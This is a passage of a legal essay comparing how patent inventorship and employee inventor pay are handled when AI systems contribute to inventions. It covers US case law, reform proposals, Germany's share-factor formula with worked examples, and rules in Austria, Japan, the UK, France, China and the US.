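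In 2021 Fortress sued a competitor, Digger Specialties, which found out about Lin and Huang during the lawsuit. Fortress agreed that both men were co-inventors. It traced Lin and added him to the patents, but Huang had left his job in 2016 without giving contact details. American law lets a court correct the list of inventors on a patent only after giving notice and a hearing to "all parties concerned".

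In *Fortress Iron, LP v. Digger Specialties, Inc*, Fortress argued that the parties concerned were people whose economic interests might suffer, and that Huang, an omitted co-inventor, could only benefit from being added. Judge Lourie (2026) rejected the argument. He wrote that an omitted co-inventor is a party concerned, and that inventorship has "legal, financial, and ownership consequences" that an inventor may contest. Because Fortress could not notify Huang, the court could not correct the patents. It held that a patent with the wrong inventors is invalid if the owner can't lawfully correct it, so Fortress lost both patents.

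Fortress asked for a rehearing in May. Its lawyers argued in *Petition for Panel Rehearing and Rehearing En Banc* (Storm and May, 2026) that Huang's rights had passed to his employer under Chinese law and then to Fortress. They said the decision gives every co-inventor a "kill switch", even one who signed away all rights on the first day of the job. An engineer could, they argued, join a competitor and then demand the removal of her name to destroy her old employer's patent. This seems to overstate the decision, which requires notice and a hearing but does not say that the inventor must consent. By the time of the petition, Fortress had found Huang and asked the patent office to add him.

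The decision gives some help to an employee whom a company leaves out in favour of an AI. Omitting her is an error that can cost the company its patent, and she has a right to a hearing on any correction whether or not she still owns a share of the patent. But if a competitor discovers the omission, most companies can find the engineer, add her name and keep the patent, so the risk may not be enough to make them credit her in the first place.

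Correcting a patent is harder when nobody knows whose name to add. According to IPWatchdog's *Correcting the Uncorrectable* (2026), AI-assisted projects are starting to leave records that show plenty of human activity but not who conceived the invention. Five engineers may have written prompts, run tests and commented on results, and each may plausibly claim to be an inventor.

If the AI conceived the whole invention, nobody can correctly be named as inventor. *Who Invented That?*, by lawyers at Crowell & Moring, points out that Fortress could have saved its patents by finding Huang in time, whereas a company in this position could remove the false inventor but would have nobody to name instead.

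Goldstein and Holman think a patent could be invalid even when a human made a real contribution to the invention. Suppose an engineer supplied half of the inventive idea and an AI supplied the other half. If the AI were a person, it would be a co-inventor, and the patent would be invalid without its name. They argue that the error would be permanent because the law does not allow anyone to add the AI's name. They call this a structural trap and note that the patent office's guidance can't remove it because courts are free to interpret the statute for themselves.

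Volpe Koenig's *If AI Can Be Rightfully Named as a Joint Inventor* draws the opposite conclusion from *Fortress Iron*. It argues that if the law can't accept an AI as an inventor without endangering the patent, the only coherent course is to treat the AI as a tool. That would protect an engineer who supplied half the idea, because the other half would not belong to a missing inventor, but it would not help an engineer who supplied none of it. Judges may well prefer this solution because the alternative could invalidate many patents on drugs and other products. However, it requires them to ignore a contribution they would count if a human had made it.

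### Abbott's proposal to name the AI

Abbott argues that if an AI did what would make a person an inventor, the patent should name the AI as inventor and the AI's owner should hold the rights. The AI would own nothing and have no legal personality. Naming it would only let the applicant record truthfully where the invention came from.

He argues mainly that if companies can't protect the results, they have less reason to invest in AI that invents, or to publish what it finds. *Safeguarding a Human Centric Patent System* also notes that some commentators think patents on AI-assisted inventions could encourage innovation more efficiently, even with an AI named as the inventor.

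Abbott also argues that when a person takes credit for a machine's invention, this harms other people more than the machine, because the title of inventor becomes worth less to those who earned it. This is a serious point for employees, because if companies routinely put an engineer's name on whatever their software produces, a future employer will learn little about her ability from a patent.

When an AI makes an invention alone, an employee has no valid claim as its inventor under present law, but her company needs to name someone and may choose her, which brings her inventor pay. Abbott's rule would end that pay. His supporters can fairly answer that she would lose nothing she was entitled to, and that inventor pay was never meant to reward people for lending their names.

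Abbott's rule is more troublesome for AI-assisted work, because the company would no longer need the engineer to get a patent. In principle she would remain a joint inventor beside the AI, and leaving her out would still be an error under *Fortress Iron*. But the company would have less reason to look for her contribution and preserve the evidence. It could name the AI alone, at little risk unless someone proved that she had contributed too. She would have to prove this, and the company would hold most of the records.

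Freelancers might do better than employees under Abbott's rule. A freelance designer who owned the AI system she worked with would own its inventions, at least until she signed a contract giving them to the client, while an employee using the company's system would not own them.

### Goldstein and Holman's proposal to name nobody

A more radical 2026 proposal by Goldstein and Holman would let the owner of an invention apply for a patent without naming an inventor. They base their case on recent work in drug discovery. In one 2025 project, an AI system generated nearly thirty million possible antibiotics. After filtering, researchers made and tested 22 of them, and one was highly active against the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*. The researchers had set the goal and the criteria, but they did not know the molecule's structure until the AI produced it.

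Another example is the search for a treatment for idiopathic multicentric Castleman's disease, a rare disorder. Human researchers had identified a promising biological target. Separately, an AI ranked every approved drug by how likely it was to treat the disease, and put adalimumab first. A patient for whom other treatments had failed then took the drug and went into long-term remission. Goldstein and Holman ask whether a human colleague who had picked adalimumab out of thousands of drugs would count as a co-inventor. They say current policy treats such a system like a pH meter, and warn that this policy will lead to invalid patents, more secrecy and less investment in new medicines.

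Under their proposal, Congress would replace "individual" with "inventive entity" in the definition of an inventor, to cover both people and AI systems. It would repeal the section that requires applicants to name the inventors and the inventors to sign an oath. It would also let any legal or equitable owner of the invention file the application. A patent's validity would no longer depend on naming everyone who contributed to the idea.

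They considered a smaller change that would stop courts from invalidating a patent because an AI had conceived some or all of the invention. They rejected it because it might tempt people with no claim to inventorship to exaggerate their part. The clearest advantage of their own version over the present system is that it removes this temptation, since a company would gain nothing from falsely naming someone as inventor.

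It would also remove most of what an employee can now rely on. The company would not have to ask her to sign anything, so she might not learn of the application. The patent would not show that she had invented anything, and a competitor could no longer challenge it on the ground that it omitted her name. If a contract promised €5,000 to each inventor named on a patent, there might be no named inventor to pay. A freelancer who had never transferred her rights could still claim to own a share, but she would have to discover the application and prove her part in the invention.

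Leaving out inventors' names could also conflict with the Paris Convention, which gives inventors the right to be named in the patent. The United States could meet that obligation by letting inventors ask to be named, but an employee might be reluctant to ask this of her employer once the law no longer required it.

Goldstein and Holman answer that the right of people to their creations is just as secure if "they (or their companies or universities)" own the resulting inventions. This is less reassuring for an employee, because her company will usually be the owner. A better answer is that nobody earns money from an invalid patent for long. If the employee's extra pay comes from her employer's exclusive rights, she may be better off as an unnamed contributor to a patent that survives than as the named inventor on one that a court strikes down. That only helps if she can still claim a share,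 and Goldstein and Holman's amendments cover filing and validity but not pay.

Congress could keep requiring owners to name the people who contributed, and let them file without an inventor only where no one qualified. A company with an entirely AI-generated antibiotic would then not have to name someone falsely, and an engineer who had altered the AI's design would still be named on the patent. But the company would still decide whether anyone qualified before anyone else saw the records.

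## How German law calculates inventor pay, and where AI enters the sum

Germany's Employee Inventions Act entitles employees to reasonable pay once their employer claims an invention they made on the job. Official guidelines set the amount with a formula that already takes into account equipment the employer supplied. A company can try to count its AI as such equipment.

### From the invention report to the payment

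An employee who makes an invention must report it without delay, in a separate message marked as an invention report. The arbitration board at the German patent office quotes the Act's requirements in case Arb.Erf. 11/24 (Schiedsstelle nach § 28 ArbEG, 2025). The report must describe the technical problem, the solution and how the invention came about. It should also list the instructions the employee received, the company know-how she used, her colleagues' contributions and what she regards as her own part. If the employer does not release the invention, it counts as claimed under the Act and the rights pass to the employer.

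Employer and employee should next agree on the pay. If they can't, the employer sets an amount, which it has to pay and cannot reclaim. The employee has two months to object, and if she stays silent the amount becomes a binding agreement. If she objects, she can go to the arbitration board, which charges no fees and proposes a settlement. The amount is

Pay = invention value × share factor × inventor's share among the co-inventors

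The method comes from the *Richtlinien für die Vergütung von Arbeitnehmererfindungen im privaten Dienst* (Bundesanzeiger, 1959), guidelines that the labour minister issued in 1959 and amended in 1983. They are not binding, but the board and the courts still use them to calculate inventors' pay. The board applies their wording loosely because they describe a typical company of the 1950s.

### What the invention is worth

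To calculate the invention value, the board usually estimates the royalty rate the employer would have agreed to pay to license the invention from an outsider, and multiplies that rate by the sales that depend on the invention. The result is normally far below the profit from the product, because no company would buy a licence that left it nothing to gain.

Large sales count for less, because an established company's brand and sales network also help to sell the product. On a scale the board proposed in 2022, sales above €3 million count at 90%, and the rate falls in steps to 20% for sales above €100 million. If sales attributable to the chassis design are €373.5 million over the life of the patent, the scale reduces them to €100 million. At a 1% royalty, the invention value is then €1 million, a fifth of what the patent was worth to the carmaker in the earlier example.

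The AI's role doesn't change this figure, because the figure is based on an imaginary licence from an outsider, and it doesn't matter how the outsider found the design. The carmaker also can't deduct the cost of running the AI. Even when a company values an invention by the savings it brings, under the guidelines it should not subtract what it spent before the invention was complete. AI could still reduce invention values in general, because it may make it easier to find ways around patents. In Arb.Erf. 11/24, the board refused to go above a royalty of 1.5% because competitors could find ways around the patent.

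### The three scores behind the share factor

The share factor is the employee's percentage of the invention value. It is usually low because the employer created and paid for working conditions that make inventing easier for an employee than for an outsider. The guidelines measure this advantage with three scores, and higher scores mean more money for the employee.

| Score | What it measures | Lowest score | Highest score |
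|---|---|---|---|
| a | Who set the problem | 1: the company set it and indicated the route to the solution | 6: the employee chose a problem outside her own area of work |
| b | How she solved it | 1: professional knowledge, company knowledge and company aids all helped | 6: none of them helped |
| c | Her position in the company | 1: head of all research | 8: no training for the job |

For score a, the board gives a 2 to most people whose job includes solving technical problems. They need only have learned of the problem through the company, even if nobody told them to solve it. A score of 1 is rare, because an employer who specified the route to the solution would leave the employee nothing creative to contribute. For score c, the guidelines give 5 to engineers in production, 4 to those in development and 3 to those in research, on the view that a company can expect more inventions from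 people who work closer to new technology.

Score b is where AI matters most. It depends on whether

- the inventor found the solution with thinking that is familiar in her occupation;
- she relied on the company's own work or knowledge;
- the company supported her with technical aids.

If all three apply, b is 1, and if none applies, b is 6. Other cases score in between, and fractions are allowed. Technical aids are the company's energy, raw materials and equipment and the labour of other staff, if they contributed substantially to the invention. The guidelines exclude the inventor's own labour and general spending on research, laboratories and apparatus that the company would have done anyway.

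The sum of the three scores gives the share factor:

| a + b + c | Share | a + b + c | Share | a + b + c | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2% | 9 | 18% | 15 | 55% |
| 4 | 4% | 10 | 21% | 16 | 63% |
| 5 | 7% | 11 | 25% | 17 | 72% |
| 6 | 10% | 12 | 32% | 18 | 81% |
| 7 | 13% | 13 | 39% | 19 | 90% |
| 8 | 15% | 14 | 47% | 20 | 100% |

The bottom right entry is theoretical, because an employee with 20 points would have made a free invention, which falls outside the rules for inventions made on the job.

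### What company AI could cost the engineer

Suppose the chassis engineer works in production and is the sole inventor. Nobody asked her for a new chassis, but she learned through her job that the old one was too heavy, so a is 3. She used her professional knowledge and some company know-how and equipment, so b is 3. For her position, c is 5. The total is 11, which entitles her to 25% of €1 million, or €250,000.

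Suppose the carmaker shows that its AI system helped so much that all three criteria for b apply in full. Score b drops from 3 to 1, and the total from 11 to 9. Her share falls to 18%, or €180,000, which is €70,000 less.

The percentages come from the official table, but the size of the drop is an assumption and is probably high. According to the board, b is usually between 1 and 2.5, depending on whether the employee used technical aids, and 2 is a frequent compromise. Technical aids alone would therefore lower her score by at most 1.5 points. An engineer in a development department would also start from lower scores for a and c.

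| Engineer with an invention worth €1 million | Without company AI | With company AI | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 3 + 3 + 5 = 11, €250,000 | 3 + 1 + 5 = 9, €180,000 | €70,000 |
| Same engineer, with the board's usual range for b | 3 + 2.5 + 5 = 10.5, €230,000 | 3 + 1 + 5 = 9, €180,000 | €50,000 |
| Development engineer | 2 + 2.5 + 4 = 8.5, €165,000 | 2 + 1 + 4 = 7, €130,000 | €35,000 |
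| Development engineer who also relied on the company's test laboratory | 2 + 1 + 4 = 7, €130,000 | 2 + 1 + 4 = 7, €130,000 | None |

The last row may describe many industrial inventors. If an employee needed the company's laboratory or workshop anyway, b may already be 1 and can't fall further, however much the AI did.

Because the table isn't proportional, losing the same two points reduces senior staff's inventor pay by a larger proportion. A head of development with scores of 2, 3 and 2 gets a 13% share. If AI reduced b to 1, the share would fall to 7%, a cut of nearly half.

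### Should the AI count in the employer's favour?

In a February 2025 editorial, *Wie humangeneriert muss Innovation heute (noch) sein?*, the legal scholar Stefan Müller counts AI tools, including the data used to train them, among the resources that the employer supplies (Müller, 2025). On its face, that would increase the employer's share and reduce the employee's pay. Müller cites a 2024 article by Wege on how the share factor controls inventor pay. Müller also reports Leistner's (2024) suggestion that the law should not assign the AI's contribution to the employer alone, so that highly qualified people still have an incentive to contribute.

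A search found no arbitration or court decision that settles how an AI's part in an invention affects the inventor's pay. The existing rules offer arguments to both the employer and the inventor.

Under the board's current practice, the employer would probably be able to show that a specialized AI system is a technical aid. The board accepts that an employee had no such aids only if she worked out the solution in her head and could write it down without tests, models or further design work. An employee who used a laboratory, a workshop or other staff does not qualify, unless these only helped to get a finished invention ready for production. An engineer who ran an AI overnight and chose from its results is in much the same position as one who ran a series of tests.

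It is less clear how many points she should lose because of the AI. A company-wide chatbot subscription looks like the general spending that the guidelines exclude. The purpose of the share factor also supports excluding it, because the board compares the employee with an independent inventor, who can buy the same subscription. A system that the carmaker trained on decades of its own crash tests gives her an advantage over outsiders, and is a much better reason to lower b. The guidelines also forbid an employer to count the same consideration more than once, so if the carmaker has lowered b because of the AI, it would have difficulty also lowering c on the ground that the AI gave her a wider view of the company's technology.

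Leistner's suggestion would not need new legislation, since under the guidelines users can give intermediate scores and should consider how much each form of support mattered. The incentive argument is more convincing for an engineer who had to understand and correct the AI's design than for one who accepted it nearly unchanged. The board could reflect that difference in score b.

### Why the AI can't take a co-inventor's share

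Only a person can be an inventor, as Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) confirmed in its *DABUS* decision (2024). The carmaker therefore can't treat the AI as a co-inventor responsible for half the invention. If it could, it would save more, because the engineer's €250,000 would shrink to €125,000.

German law gives the right to a patent to whoever made the invention, and co-inventors each hold a share of that right. An AI can't hold the right or pass it to the employer. If the engineer is the only human inventor, she holds the entire inventor's share, and the employer can account for the AI's contribution only in the share factor.

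The engineer's pay therefore falls less when an AI contributes than when a human colleague makes the same contribution. Her pay would fall by half with the colleague, but it falls by 28% with the AI in the worked example. The carmaker saves money when the contributor is an AI, because it keeps what the engineer loses, whereas it would have to pay a human colleague.

The employer can still reduce her share by adding human co-inventors, such as the specialist who trained the AI or the manager who ordered its use. Arb.Erf. 11/24 shows how this can happen without any AI. None of a project's fifteen staff reported an invention, and the patent application named only the project manager. When he claimed the full inventor's share, the company said there had been at least two equal inventors. The board found nothing in the documents to show that he alone had made the invention, and proposed giving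 him half.

In Arb.Erf. 21/24, the Schiedsstelle nach § 28 ArbEG (2025) proposed to disregard a start-up's managing director as a co-inventor when calculating an employee's pay. The board's practice is to reject a claim that a director was a co-inventor if he has no technical training and the employer can't plausibly explain what he contributed. Ordering an AI search would presumably not be enough of a contribution.

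### Denying that the employee invented anything

An employer that wants to pay nothing has to argue that the engineer was not an inventor at all. German law requires an identifiable creative contribution to the solution that the patent protects, and mere help in putting the solution into practice is not enough. If the AI produced the finished chassis and the engineer only prepared it for production, the Act does not apply to her, and her salary covers the work. (The BGH has left open how much human influence over an AI is enough to make someone an inventor.)

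This argument is hard to reconcile with seeking a patent, because the carmaker must name a person as the inventor. If it names another employee, it will owe that employee the pay. It also cannot name someone and ask to add to the patent's description that an AI generated the invention, because the BGH held in *DABUS* that such an application does not meet the requirements. The engineer could reasonably ask why the company told the patent office that a person made the invention but told her that the AI did.

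The company also can't withhold her pay just because the AI's role might make the patent invalid. Under the guidelines, the company has to keep paying until a court annuls the patent, since it benefits from the patent until then. The main exception is a patent that has already lost its economic effect because competitors now use the invention without fearing a lawsuit.

Denying inventorship gives the employer one tactical advantage. The arbitration board has no power to decide who made an invention, although it sometimes gives a provisional view to help the two sides settle. Only the patent chambers of the regional courts can decide, so the employee loses free arbitration on that question. Even in arbitration, professional help can be expensive. The employee in Arb.Erf. 21/24 had spent €20,265 on patent attorneys, and the board refused to recommend that his employer contribute, because he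 could have represented himself.

### When nobody reports the invention

An employee who never reports an invention can also lose the pay for it. The same arbitration case concerned fifteen developments by an architect and engineer at the start-up. The company had applied for patents on seven and left him off one of the applications. It said he had not reported that invention or any of the eight it had not tried to patent. The board concluded that, as things stood, he could claim pay only for the six inventions whose patent applications named him.

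Its reasoning starts from employment law. Technical solutions that employees develop at work belong to the employer at every stage, and the employees' salary pays for them, as the Schiedsstelle nach § 28 ArbEG (2025) also stated in Arb.Erf. 46/23. Extra pay compensates an employee for losing the right to a patent. Until the employee reports an invention, the employer may treat the work as an ordinary result and use it without seeking protection.

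An exception applies if the employer applies for a patent itself and thereby shows that it already knew about the invention and who had made it. The BGH established this in *Haftetikett* (2006), and it can greatly help an employee who has neglected her duties. In Arb.Erf. 59/20, a dispute over a released invention, the Schiedsstelle nach § 28 ArbEG (2024) remarked that the ruling gives such an inventor the full right to the patent.

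AI makes unreported inventions more likely. An engineer who thinks of the chassis as the software's work may not realize that her alterations could be an invention, and her employer has no financial reason to tell her. If the carmaker keeps the design secret, no patent application will trigger the exception. The guidelines require employers to pay the same for secret inventions as for patented ones, and to allow for the inventor's loss of public recognition. But she can rely on that only if her employer has claimed the invention, which normally requires a report.

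### How much money is at stake

Pay varies widely from one invention to another. In the BGH's *antimykotischer Nagellack* judgment (2012), a manager at a pharmaceutical company had received €1,078,693.31 for co-inventing a nail varnish that treats fungal infections. His share among the co-inventors was only 10% at first and 14.5% from 1999, and the share factor was 16.1%. He sought more, calculating that the invention had been worth $448 million to the company, about ten times the $44 million on which his pay was based. The court dismissed the claim. It held that an invention's value is the price its use would fetch on the market, and that the product's profits also depend on other things.

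In the same case, the company had originally calculated a share factor of 18% for the inventor, but used an average of 16.1% for all the inventors. Based on what he received, this small reduction cost him about €127,000. The appeal court accepted that it had put him at a disadvantage, but did not consider the disadvantage serious enough to make the agreement unfair.

The sums were much smaller for the project manager in Arb.Erf. 11/24. The board assumed eight years of sales at 7,000 devices a year and €1,370 each, and attributed 5% of that revenue to the invention. At a royalty of 1.5%, the invention value was €57,540. The board attributed half of that to him and applied a share factor of 13%, which gave him €3,740.10. If company AI had reduced his score for b from 2 to 1, his share factor would have been 10% and he would have lost about €860. Few people would go to court over that amount,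 so an employer who routinely made such deductions might rarely be challenged.

Employers sometimes introduce a deduction after years of paying without one. The BGH's *Chemische Verbrauchsmaterialien* judgment (2024) concerned a chemist who helped invent dental materials. His employer set his pay in 2012 without applying a share factor and kept to those terms for years. It gave him notice in October 2017, and in April 2018 it sent him accounts that applied a share factor of 15%. He claimed a further €10,616.02 for 2017 and €10,830.18 for 2018.

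The BGH held that both employers and employees can challenge grossly unfair pay terms. As a rule of thumb, terms are suspect if they give the employee less than half or more than double what the guidelines would. But a court has to compare the total amounts, not just the share factors. If the pay is too high, the court must also consider who set the terms and how long both sides followed them. The appeal court had not done this, so the BGH sent the case back.

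This test would give little protection to an engineer who had agreed to a deduction for AI. In the worked example, €180,000 is 72% of €250,000, well above the 50% at which terms usually become suspect. Even if a later decision held that AI should not have lowered her score, she probably could not reopen the agreement on this ground. She should therefore dispute the deduction before she signs, or within two months if the employer sets the pay itself.

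### Who has to prove what

The employee must prove that she is entitled to pay, including that she made or helped to make the invention. She doesn't have to prove the company's sales, which she usually can't know. The employer must search its own records and give her the information she needs to estimate the invention value. If it has given her reason to distrust its figures, she can demand proper accounts, with receipts where these are customary. But an employee who has already agreed on her pay must first show some likelihood that the agreement was grossly unfair, as the BGH explained in the nail varnish case.

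A company that wants to lower score b should also have to say which aids it supplied. In Arb.Erf. 21/24, the start-up claimed that it had fully supported the employee with technical aids but did not name any. The employee admitted that he had used some. The Schiedsstelle gave the company credit for only half of that criterion and set b at 3.5, which made the share factor 14%. By the same logic, a carmaker that says its engineers use AI would also need to show which system the engineer used and what it contributed to the chassis.

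In that case, the start-up's claims about its software, some of it AI, helped the employee. It had boasted that the software planned projects almost automatically, cut costs by 30% and made gross margins of up to 25% possible. The start-up proposed a royalty of 0.3%, which it considered normal for its traditional industry, but the board proposed 1.5% because of those claims. If the company starts to use the inventions, their value will be calculated at five times what the company's rate would give.

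An employee's most useful record is a full invention report, because she may lose access to the AI's logs when she leaves the company. Under the Act, she should attach existing records that help to explain the invention, and the employer must confirm when it received the report. The attachments could include her instructions to the AI, the design it produced, and dated notes of what she changed and why. A note of the essential solution, written before she ran the AI, would be especially valuable because it would support both her claim to be the inventor and a higher score for b. She should also record who raised the problem, and whether the AI was a product anyone could buy or one the company had trained on its own data.

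She can't safely leave the AI out, because the report should mention the company resources behind the invention, and the logs may later show that she used it. Careless records can also do harm. In Arb.Erf. 11/24, the Schiedsstelle took particular interest in an email the project manager had sent during the project, describing what he evidently thought was the patentable idea. He described a way of winding up a cable, but the patent protected something else.

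## Inventor pay in other countries

Few countries calculate inventor pay as precisely as Germany. Austrian law sets broad criteria but has no table of percentages, and American employers owe inventors only what they have promised them. An employer who claims that an AI did much of the work can therefore save a large sum in one country and nothing in another.

### Austria

An Austrian employee is entitled to special pay when her employer takes over an invention she made on the job. If the employer hired her expressly to invent and she mainly does that, she gets extra only to the extent that her higher salary doesn't already cover the invention. JUSLINE's *§ 9 PatG*, the text of section 9 of the Patent Act, lists what matters in setting the amount:

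- the invention's economic importance to the business;
- any other use of the invention, in Austria or abroad;
- how far the business's suggestions, experience, preliminary work or aids, or the employer's instructions, helped to bring the invention about.

The wording dates from 1970, but the last item fits a company AI well. A system that proposes forty chassis designs makes suggestions, does preliminary work and serves as an aid.

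An Austrian engineer may have more to lose from crediting AI systems than a German one, because Austria's section 9 sets no minimum score for company support. Showing that an outsider could have bought the same chatbot subscription also helps her less, because what matters in Austria is how much the aid contributed to this invention. But the aid must come from the employer's business, so a subscription she pays for herself shouldn't reduce her pay.

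### Japan

Article 35 of Japan's Patent Act entitles employees to reasonable pay for inventions whose patent rights pass to the employer. For older inventions, courts set the amount themselves:

Pay = profit from exclusivity × (1 − employer's contribution) × inventor's share among the co-inventors

An employer may use an employee's invention without owning the patent, so courts count only what the employer gains by keeping others out, which is licence income or the extra sales it makes because competitors can't use the invention. An AI's part in the invention doesn't change this figure, but could raise the employer's contribution.

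The blue LED case shows how much an inventor's pay can depend on the percentage of profit credited to the inventor. The chemical company Nichia had paid its employee Shuji Nakamura ¥20,000 for the patent. In January 2004, the Tokyo District Court put Nichia's profit from exclusivity at about ¥120.9 billion and Nakamura's contribution at half, which came to ¥60.4 billion. It awarded ¥20 billion because he had asked for no more. A year later, the Tokyo High Court proposed a settlement, putting the inventor's contribution at 5% and the profit at roughly a tenth of the earlier figure. Together, these changes reduced the calculated pay about a hundredfold. Nakamura settled for about ¥844 million, including interest, for all his inventions at the company.

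Low percentages then became normal. In early cases, courts put the inventor's contribution at between 2% and 65%, according to Makiyama's (牧山, 2010) *職務発明における相当の対価*, a study of how courts set reasonable pay. In ten later appeal judgments, they put it at 10% six times, 6% once and 5% three times. Makiyama finds it strange that such varied inventions all ended up at 10% or less, and notes that the courts gave no clear basis for this.

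When the inventor's percentage is this low, a small deduction for AI cuts the pay sharply. On the €5 million chassis patent, an engineer with a 5% contribution would get €250,000. If a court raised the employer's contribution from 95% to 97% because of its AI, she would get €150,000. The same two-point deduction would have cut Nakamura's pay by only 4% on the district court's figures.

A former Sony employee sought ¥500 million in a dispute over copy protection for digital devices. The lower court put Sony's contribution at 95% and the employee's share among the co-inventors at 50%, which left the employee 2.5% of the profit, and held that bonuses already paid had covered that amount. In *職務発明対価請求控訴事件* (2025), Japan's IP High Court recalculated the profit from the patents' place on a list of patents essential to the DVD video standard and awarded ¥33,789,124.

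In *職務発明対価等請求控訴事件* (2026), Japan's IP High Court ordered the credit card company Epos Card to pay its former representative director ¥18,491,370 of the ¥100 million he had sought. He had co-invented a system that gives customers bonus points for shopping at businesses they select in advance, which the court treated as an employee invention. A Japanese company that names a director in an engineer's place may therefore still owe inventor pay, unlike a German one, although a director may be less inclined to demand it.

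For newer inventions, the company's own rules usually determine the amount. Under a 2004 reform, courts must respect those rules unless the resulting pay is unreasonable. They judge this mainly by whether the employer consulted employees about the rules, disclosed them and listened to the inventor's views on the amount. Since April 2016, when a 2015 reform took effect, a company can also own the right to a patent from the start if its rules provide for this in advance. The company then owes the inventor a "reasonable benefit", which can be something other than money, such as stock options.

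A Japanese company can therefore cut pay because of AI most easily by writing the deduction into its rules. It could halve the bonus for any invention made with its own AI system, and if it consulted its staff properly, an engineer would have difficulty challenging the result. If the company has no rules, or a court finds the pay unreasonable, the court weighs the company's and the engineer's contributions itself. Yasuda and Aoki (安田 and 青木, 2026), in *スタートアップにおける職務発明規程策定時のポイント*, a guide to drafting such rules, observe that start-ups often give employee inventions too little thought.

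Japan is also debating AI inventions, but so far mainly over who counts as an inventor. Mitsubishi UFJ Research and Consulting's *AI発明の保護に関する調査研究報告書* (2026), a study for the patent office, reports interviews with eleven companies and research bodies. Eight wanted to keep the current test, under which an inventor must have taken a creative part in the technical core of the invention. Those who wanted a change argued that people who give an AI a new problem, or evaluate what it invents, should qualify if they contribute enough. Many wanted official guidance but feared that strict guidance would leave some inventions with no recognized inventor. The Japan Patent Office's *特許制度に関する検討課題について* (2026), a June paper for its advisory panel, proposed only further study and did not address pay.

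A broader definition of "inventor" would help some employees at the expense of others. According to AIPPI, the government's 2025 intellectual property plan names AI developers, prompt engineers and people who review the output as possible inventors. If the chassis engineer had to share equally with one person in each of those roles, her €250,000 would fall to €62,500. Nakayama (中山, 2026), in *AIと特許法をめぐる9つの論点*, thinks the developer of a specialized AI might qualify as an inventor if the system was built to produce that particular output, but might not if the system resembles laboratory equipment.

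### United Kingdom

British employees can claim compensation for an invention only in exceptional cases. Latham & Watkins' *Unilever too big to pay* (2019) explains that the patent must have been of "outstanding benefit" to the employer, given the size and nature of its business. A court may then award the inventor a fair share of that benefit.

The leading case concerns Ian Shanks, who worked for a research company in the Unilever group in the 1980s. He invented a device for measuring glucose and built the first prototype at home. According to the UK Supreme Court, the research company transferred the rights to its parent for £100. Unilever never used the invention in its own products. Kluwer Patent Blog's *Shanks v Unilever* (2019) reports that Unilever received £19.55 million from seven sets of licences and about £5 million from selling the patents.

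Shanks claimed compensation in 2006 and lost at the patent office, the High Court and the Court of Appeal, partly because £24 million looked small beside Unilever's total sales. The Supreme Court rejected that comparison in 2019. The judges instead compared the benefit of his patents with that of other patents from the same research company, according to the passage quoted in *Shanks v Unilever Plc and Others*. Gowling WLG's *Shanks v Unilever* concludes that an employer has no "too big to pay" defence as such.

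Carpmaels & Ransford's *Shanks a million (or two)* notes that the court set the fair share at 5%, adopting the patent office hearing officer's figure. Five per cent of £24 million is £1.2 million. The court then added the equivalent of roughly eighteen years' inflation, at an average of 2.8% a year, which brought the award to about £2 million.

An employer could cite an employee's use of AI to argue that she should get a smaller share. Under section 41 of the Patents Act 1977, a court must consider the employee's effort and skill, and the facilities and other assistance the employer provided. Shanks got only 5% although he had started with a toy microscope kit, so an engineer who relied on her employer's AI might well get less. At 3%, his award would have been £1.2 million.

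AI could also affect whether a patent counts as outstanding. A valuable patent stands out less if AI helps the research department produce many others like it, and more if AI produces mostly worthless ones. This makes no practical difference to most employees. A chassis patent worth €5 million is unlikely to be outstanding by a large carmaker's standards, so the engineer would probably get no inventor pay even without AI.

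### France and China

French law requires employers to pay extra for inventions made by employees whose job includes inventing. The Intellectual Property Code sets no amount and leaves the terms to collective agreements, company agreements and employment contracts. Many inventors therefore depend on their company's bonus scale. If that scale gives each inventor a fixed sum, an AI's contribution doesn't reduce the payment, and the company can save money only by denying that the employee was an inventor.

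AI matters more for inventions outside the employee's assigned work. These normally belong to the employee, but as WIPO explains, the employer can claim them if they were made using techniques, means or data specific to the company. Suppose a French purchasing manager at a carmaker designs a better chassis in the evenings. She can argue that she made it without her employer's resources if she used a chatbot that anyone can buy, but the company has a much better claim if she used its own system, trained on its crash tests.

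The employer would then owe the inventor a "fair price", which a conciliation commission or court sets if the two sides can't agree. The commission or court must consider the invention's industrial and commercial value and what each side originally contributed. The AI would thus both give her employer a claim to the invention and reduce the price she receives for it.

French employers also have to tell an inventor when they apply for a patent on her invention and when the patent is granted. This helps an engineer who would otherwise never hear of the application, but only if the company accepts that she is the inventor.

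In China, an employer owns an invention if the employee made it as part of her job or mainly by using the employer's material and technical resources. An employee who relies on company AI for a project outside her duties could therefore lose ownership, although WIPO notes that a contract can give it back to her. In Russia, if an invention is unrelated to the employee's duties or a specific assignment, her use of the employer's resources only entitles the employer to demand a non-exclusive licence.

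Chinese employers can agree on inventor pay with their staff or set it in company rules. If they have done neither, the patent regulations in force since January 2024 require a reward of at least 4,000 yuan for each invention patent. The inventor is also entitled to a share of the proceeds. Under the law on putting scientific results to use, the default is at least half the net income from selling or licensing the invention. If the company uses the invention itself, it must pay at least 5% of the resulting operating profit each year for three to five years.

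If we count only the €650,000 a year in extra profit from the chassis patent, the 5% rule would bring €32,500 a year, or between €97,500 and €162,500 in total. Good equipment supplied by the employer doesn't reduce the reward or the percentage. A Chinese company that wants to pay less because of AI should therefore make an agreement in advance. Otherwise it has to argue that the engineer wasn't an inventor, which could undermine its own patent if there was no other inventor.

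### United States

American law gives employees in private companies no general right to inventor pay. Someone hired to make a particular invention must hand over the patent in return for her salary, a duty the Supreme Court set out in *United States v. Dubilier Condenser Corp.* in 1933. According to WIPO, working in the same general field isn't enough to create this duty.

Most companies instead rely on contract clauses, which some states limit. California, for example, protects inventions that employees develop entirely on their own time without the employer's equipment, supplies, facilities or trade secrets. Here too, AI could reduce an employee's ownership rights more than her pay. An engineer who spends an evening on a private project may lose that protection if she enters even a few prompts through her employer's AI account.

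Extra pay comes from company bonuses. Suppose a company pays each inventor $1,000 when it files a patent application and another $2,000 when the patent is granted. An engineer named as an inventor gets $3,000 whether the AI did a tenth of the work or nine-tenths, while one who is left out gets nothing. The company would be foolish to risk its patent by leaving out a real inventor to save $3,000, when it could spend less by changing the bonus scheme.

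### Dividing university royalties

Universities often give inventors a set share of the income from licensing their patents. In the United States, the Bayh-Dole Act lets each university choose the percentage.

Suppose a university earns $1 million from a licence, deducts $100,000 in costs and gives a third of the remaining $900,000 to the inventors. A professor, a postdoctoral researcher and a student invented the product with the help of an AI, and they divide the $300,000 equally.

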